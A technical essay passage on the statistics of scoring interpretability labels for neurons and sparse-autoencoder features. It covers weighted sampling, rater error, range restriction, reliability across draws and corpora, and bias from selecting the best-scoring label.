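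With $\eta$ = 0.23 and the study's default $\beta$ of 0.05, the probability that the concept is present is 0.15 if two of three answers are yes and 0.66 if all three are. A majority vote would record the concept as present in both cases. The correlation uses these probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. SigLIP can also supply a separate $\beta$ for each image, so the probabilities then combine human and machine judgment.

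Reducing the number of ratings this much requires both guided sampling and pooling. In a simulation with 23% error, pooling without guided sampling took 25 times as many ratings as the two together to reach the same accuracy, and uniform sampling with a majority vote took 40 times as many.

The full study tested labels from five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image models. The highest average correlations were about 0.2. *Linear Explanations*, which fits its labels to the whole range of activations, did best, and newer methods built on language models did not beat simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to the newer methods' focus on the strongest activations.

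The size of the lead is less certain than the ranking, because the winning method, *Linear Explanations*, used SigLIP to write its labels, and SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities for scoring them. With the same $\beta$ for every image, it still came first, but on one of the two models it averaged 0.102 against 0.093 for the runner-up, a gap too small to rule out chance. When a judge shares errors with a labelling method, its scores can be biased towards that method no matter how well the researcher draws the sample.

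### What weights cannot repair

Weights restore only the proportions of the corpus. If computer code makes up 5% of the corpus but 40% of a product's traffic, a researcher can multiply the weights of code inputs by 8 and those of other inputs by 0.63, provided the code in the corpus is similar to the code in the traffic. Reweighting can't help if the corpus contains no code, or if a feature is almost never active in it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests a feature only if there are at least 15 activating samples in two million tokens. Below some such number, a researcher needs a larger corpus, whatever the sampling scheme.

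When the label is rare, rater error distorts the estimate more than an unrepresentative corpus does, and weighting magnifies the error. Suppose a rater is wrong on 1% of tokens. Among the 850 inactive tokens in the banded sample, the rater wrongly marks eight or nine as fitting the label, and each counts as 1,175 tokens. The estimated number of false positives rises from 1,500 to about 11,500, and measured precision falls from 0.19 to 0.03. At the Mechanical Turk workers' 23% error rate, even a perfect label for this feature would have a measured correlation of 0.04.

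Subtracting the expected errors is impractical. If raters err 23% of the time and the researcher's estimate of that rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected number of false positives is off by about 18,500. Pooling ratings helps only with many raters. If a concept is present on one input in a thousand and three raters with that error rate all say yes, the chance that it is present is only 3.6%. Six must all say yes before the chance passes 50%. Real raters also tend to misjudge the same ambiguous inputs, so six may not be enough.

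Rechecking the judge's "fits" verdicts takes less work. The judge with the 1% error rate marks only about ten of the 850 inactive tokens as "fits", and a careful person can recheck all of them in a few minutes. It is best to start with the highest weights, because in the classifier-guided sample one wrong "fits" adds 2,339 false positives to the estimate if the token is unflagged, compared with 12 if it is flagged. The recheck does not catch fits that the judge missed, but at a 1% error rate those change the total by only about 1%.

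Tokens from the same document present a different problem, because they make a sample look more informative than it is. If a label for a topic wrongly fits one token in a passage, it probably fits several others there. When the researcher judges $m$ tokens per passage and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts within a passage, the variance of an estimated mean grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

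The 850 inactive tokens could come from just over 13 passages of 64 tokens. With a $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 7.3, and the 850 tokens carry as much information as 116 independent ones. The weighted estimate still estimates the right value, but an interval that treats the tokens as independent is much too narrow.

Drawing one token per document avoids the problem but gives the judge more to read. Otherwise, the researcher can compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole documents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* resamples whole articles and training runs to check its finding that the most important features rarely recur between runs.

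## Comparing features when features were themselves selected

Weighted sampling can give a sound score for one feature's label, but researchers usually want to compare many features, for example to check one score against another or to find out which autoencoder has the clearer features. The features being compared have nearly always been selected themselves, and that selection can distort the comparison even if every individual score is accurate.

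### Which features get a score

Some features drop out because they are rarely active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* drew 2,000 random features of the language model Apertus-8B to get about 250 that were active enough to test. Across four corpora, 264 features had at least one passage that activated them strongly enough, but only 130 had ten.

Other features drop out because nobody has scored them or because the scorer fails. Among the first 1,200 features of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chen found stored fuzzing runs for only 12. Chen also rescored 500 GPT-2 features with another model, Gemma 3 27B, but a quarter of that model's responses were malformed, and Chen could compare only 386 of the features.

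Many studies deliberately keep the features that score well. If the kept features have similar scores, range restriction works as it does for inputs. The spread ratio $u$ is then the standard deviation of scores among the kept features divided by the standard deviation among all features, and the correlation between these scores and any other score usually shrinks.

Selecting on two scores at once distorts their correlation more than selecting on one. Suppose two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.5 over all features, and a study keeps the 10% of features with the highest average of the two. Among those features the correlation is −0.33, because a feature with a mediocre score on one test needs a high score on the other to be kept.

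### A correlation among high scorers

Huang and colleagues audited 300 labels drawn from the about 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Among these labels, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. Because the sample included only high-scoring neurons, this correlation does not establish that simulation scores are a poor guide to whether a label is right across the full range of scores.

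The scores in this group all lie between 0.8 and 1. The spread over all neurons has to be estimated. Atkinson and Feucht report that the neurons in one layer averaged 0.147 and that a score of 0.718 is higher than about 98.5% of neurons' scores. If scores are roughly normal, the standard deviation is about 0.26 over all neurons and about 0.05 among those scoring above 0.8, so $u$ is about 0.2. A correlation of 0.5 over all neurons would then fall to 0.11 in the audited group, and one of 0.8 would fall to 0.26.

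Shrinkage alone does not explain a negative value. With 300 neurons, the 95% confidence interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, which excludes 0.11. Correcting −0.1 with Thorndike's Case 2 would give −0.45 over all neurons, implying that labels with low simulation scores tend to be more accurate. That is hard to believe, because randomly paired labels had an F1 of zero in the audit, and Chen found that labels shuffled among neurons of the same network averaged only 0.017 on simulation, though with a different simulator. A nonlinear relation between the two scores is the more likely explanation.

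Two invented cases show what cannot be learned from the 300 neurons alone. In the first, average F1 rises steadily from 0.2 at a simulation score of zero to 0.56 at a score of 0.8, then levels off, with a scatter of 0.15 throughout. In the second, average F1 is 0.56 at every simulation score, with the same scatter. Among neurons scoring at least 0.8, the correlation between simulation score and F1 is zero in both cases, and no calculation on those neurons can tell the cases apart. Over all neurons, the correlation is about 0.6 in the first case and zero in the second.

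For someone who already uses only labels scoring above 0.8, the −0.1 does suggest that raising the cut-off to 0.9 would not make the labels more accurate.

To learn the relation over all neurons, a researcher has to audit some with low scores, which is possible because Bills and colleagues released all their labels. If the true correlation is 0.5, a random sample of 300 neurons would typically give a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.58. But only about two of those neurons would score above 0.8, so the sample would reveal almost nothing about the best labels. Drawing 60 neurons from each of five bands of simulation score, and weighting each neuron by the number of neurons in its band, would provide information about both the whole population and the best labels with the same number of audits.

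### How restriction lowers reliability

Reliability limits how strongly the scores from two tests can correlate. It is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between features rather than chance variation in a particular test. If two tests have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and independent errors, the correlation between their scores cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$, apart from sampling error.

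Reliability depends on which features are in the comparison. Let the variance of the scores over all features be 1. If the reliability is $\rho$, the error variance is $1-\rho$. Now keep a group of features whose scores have variance $u^2$. If the tests are as noisy for this group as for the rest, the error variance is still $1-\rho$, and it makes up a larger share of the total. The reliability in the group is therefore

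$$\rho_{\text{restricted}} = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{u^2}.$$

Le and Schmidt use this formula to convert between the reliability among applicants and the reliability among employees. If the reliability over the full range is 0.80 and $u$ is 0.5, the restricted reliability is $1 - 0.20/0.25 = 0.20$.

| Reliability over all features | $u$ = 0.8 | $u$ = 0.6 | $u$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
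| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | impossible | impossible |

The impossible cells are those where the formula gives a negative number. Error alone would make the spread wider than $u$ implies in these cells, so a $u$ this low would mean the assumption of equal noise is wrong.

The formula also requires a $u$ computed from scores that were not used to select the features. Selecting by a noisy score narrows the spread of that score's errors as well as the spread of real differences. Suppose the reliability is 0.80 and selection halves the spread of the scores used to select. If the distributions are normal, fresh scores for the selected features will still have 0.72 of the full spread, and two fresh tests will correlate at about 0.62. Using $u = 0.5$ in the formula would give 0.20, which greatly overstates the loss of reliability.

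### Scoring the same features again

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* is the most thorough study of how repeatable feature scores are. It examined four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) on autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. To compute purity, a scorer first rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the label. Purity then measures how well the feature's activation ranks texts with the concept above texts without it.

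The study changed one part of the procedure at a time. It used text from four corpora: the Pile (on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, and computer code. It drew ten random examples from each feature's 100 most activating passages, and repeated the draw five times with a new label each time. Two language models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, wrote the labels. Gemini Flash scored every label, both in its original wording and in three paraphrases.

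The table gives the intraclass correlation, an estimate of reliability, for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
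| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation or detection score, but simulation and purity scores showed almost no agreement between different draws of examples. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another no more than expected by chance. When only the wording of the labels changed, the overlap was 28 times the chance level on Pythia-160M and 44 times on Apertus-8B.

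One Pythia feature received very different simulation scores for the same label. Three of its five draws produced the label "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 all three times.

The study also compared a standard autoencoder with two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. In its appendix, the choice of design accounts for at most 3% of the variance in every score except detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounts for 15%. The main text gives slightly different shares, such as 11% for that case. The draw accounts for about half of the variance in simulation scores and over 60% in purity scores. These percentages add up to 100 but leave out lasting differences between features, so they show only how large the included sources of variation are relative to each other.

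Architectures can differ in average score even when architecture explains only a small share of the variance. On Pythia-160M, the standard autoencoder averaged 0.76 on simulation and the Matryoshka one 0.60. With between 100 and 250 features in each group, the standard error of that gap would be 0.03 to 0.05, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. On Apertus-8B, however, the Matryoshka autoencoder scored highest. Mean simulation scores on Pythia-160M also varied by more than this gap across the five draws, from −0.12 to 0.52. If two papers each used one draw, a gap of 0.16 between their averages would therefore be weak evidence for either architecture.

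### Why the scores did not repeat

Near-zero reliability could mean that the tests were too small and noisy, that the features hardly differ in how well their labels fit, or that the restricted choice of examples hid the differences.

Noise is certainly part of the explanation. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages per feature. Around an average score of 0.62, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, and the published standard deviations across features within a draw are only about 0.05 to 0.06. For simulation, the printed prompt calls for one predicted number per text, although the paper describes the score as token-level. If the label is useless, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.33 over ten texts or 0.23 over twenty. The published standard deviations run from 0.21 to 0.35, so chance could account for most of the spread.

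Something other than chance also affected the simulation scores. The five draws averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. They rank in the same order on both models, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Even worthless labels should average zero, but the −0.12 on Pythia-160M, taken over 239 features, is about eight standard errors below zero. Something in the procedure must have moved all the scores together, perhaps a fixed random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list.

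The reliability measure used for the draws counts a shift shared equally by all features as error, even though such a shift leaves their order unchanged. Approximately removing the shift, using the published means and standard deviations, raises reliability for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus-8B. These values are still low, which means the features' order hardly repeated between draws.

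On Apertus-8B, detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 both when the labelling model changed and when the draw changed, but reliability was 0.85 across labelling models and 0.07 across draws, so closely spaced scores alone don't explain the low reliability. Changing the labelling model left the test passages the same, so each feature kept whatever advantage or handicap its passages gave it, and the calculation counted that as a lasting difference between features. The high figures for labelling model and wording therefore show that a score repeats on the same passages, but not that it describes the feature.

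The published figures are consistent with both of the other explanations. Every draw came from a feature's top 100 passages out of 10,000, so labels that all fit strong activations would get similar scores even if some failed badly on weaker activations or inactive text. The labels could equally be of similar quality over the whole corpus. Distinguishing the two would require redrawing the examples from the whole range and checking whether reliability rises.

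Chen's data provide an uncontrolled contrast. Chen split the test passages for 49 GPT-2 features into halves and estimated how closely scores could agree given the noise. This ceiling was 0.925 on one test set and 0.888 on another, both of which mixed active and inactive passages. These values are consistent with a wider range of inputs bringing out real differences between features. But Chen also used a different scorer, kept the labels fixed, and scored every token in the passages, which gave several hundred data points per feature. Any of these choices could have raised the agreement.

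More draws would reduce the noise, whatever its source. If a single draw has reliability $\rho$, the average of $m$ independent draws has reliability

$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For detection on Pythia-160M, where $\rho$ is 0.18, averaging five draws would raise it to 0.52 and averaging fourteen would raise it to 0.75. For detection on Apertus-8B, reaching even 0.5 would take fourteen draws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* advises researchers to repeat the draw before they interpret a difference between architectures, and treats a reliability below 0.5 as a warning. This is sensible, but averaging more draws from the same narrow range makes the score steadier only for that range.

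### Changing the corpus

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* acknowledges that low agreement between corpora needs a different interpretation. If a feature is active on one kind of text but not another, its label may be good for one corpus and poor for the other, and the change in score then reflects the feature itself. One Pythia feature got labels about products and services on the Pile and C4 but about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia. Its simulation score was 0.81 on the Pile and 0.44 on Wikipedia.

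The paper argues that specialisation cannot be the whole explanation because agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. That argument is reasonable, but a new corpus also brings new passages, and new passages from the same corpus were already enough to scramble the ranking for simulation. Agreement between corpora would therefore be low with or without specialisation. To detect specialisation, a researcher would need to take several draws from each corpus and show that scores agree better within a corpus than between corpora.

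Two reliabilities are comparable as measures of noise only if the scores in the two groups of features have similar spreads. In the table, detection scores on Apertus-8B have a higher reliability across four corpora (0.41) than across five draws from one corpus (0.07), yet the individual scores were noisier across corpora. Working back from the reliabilities, the typical error was about 0.11 across corpora and 0.05 across draws. Reliability was still higher across corpora because the scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.05 in the draws.

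### Choosing the best of several labels

Researchers may also select labels, by having a language model write several for a feature, testing them all and publishing the one with the highest score. That score is biased upwards, because it is likely to be partly due to chance.

The size of the bias depends on how much of the variation between labels is noise. Let the labels' true scores have variance $\sigma_t^2$ and the test errors variance $\sigma_e^2$, both normally distributed and independent from label to label. The best of $k$ labels then beats the average label by

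$$c_k\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $c_k$ is 0.56 for two labels, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. A share $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of this lead is luck. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and errors one of 0.10, the best of five labels leads by 0.13 on average, and 0.10 of that will disappear in a new test.

The algebra feature is an extreme case. Its simulation score averaged 0.26 over the five draws, but someone who published only the best draw would report 0.73, although the labels were nearly the same.

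Testing all the labels on the same passages makes the choice between them fairer, because hard passages lower every label's score. It doesn't remove the bias, since particular passages can still suit one label better than another. Chen scored 105 published labels for 49 features, most of which had two labels each, on two test sets, then split each set in half and compared the top-scoring labels from the two halves. The top-scoring label differed between halves for 25% of features on one set and 31% on the other. Picking at random would have produced a difference about 52% of the time, so the scores help in choosing a label, but the top-scoring label is often wrong.

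Revising a label in response to its test results creates the same problem. Bills and colleagues raised scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples to a label, then revise the label based on how the neuron responded to them. The revised label may well be better, but measuring the improvement requires inputs that played no part in the revision.

Features chosen for their high scores likewise score lower, on average, when retested. A feature's expected score on a fresh test is the average over all features plus the reliability $\rho$ times the difference between its original score and that average. For a neuron that scores 0.87 in a layer where the average is 0.147, the expected score on new excerpts is 0.73 if the reliability is 0.8, and 0.51 if it is 0.5. Some of the neurons that OpenAI counted as scoring at least 0.8 on ten excerpts would probably score below 0.8 on ten others.

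The researcher can avoid this bias by choosing a label on one set of inputs and reporting its score on another set, drawn in the same way from the same population. Selection does not bias the second score, however many labels the researcher tried. If there are too few inputs for two sets, the researcher can split them in half, choose a label on each half, score it on the other half, and average the two scores. If the two choices differ, the average estimates how well the selection procedure performs, and the published label still needs its own test on new inputs.
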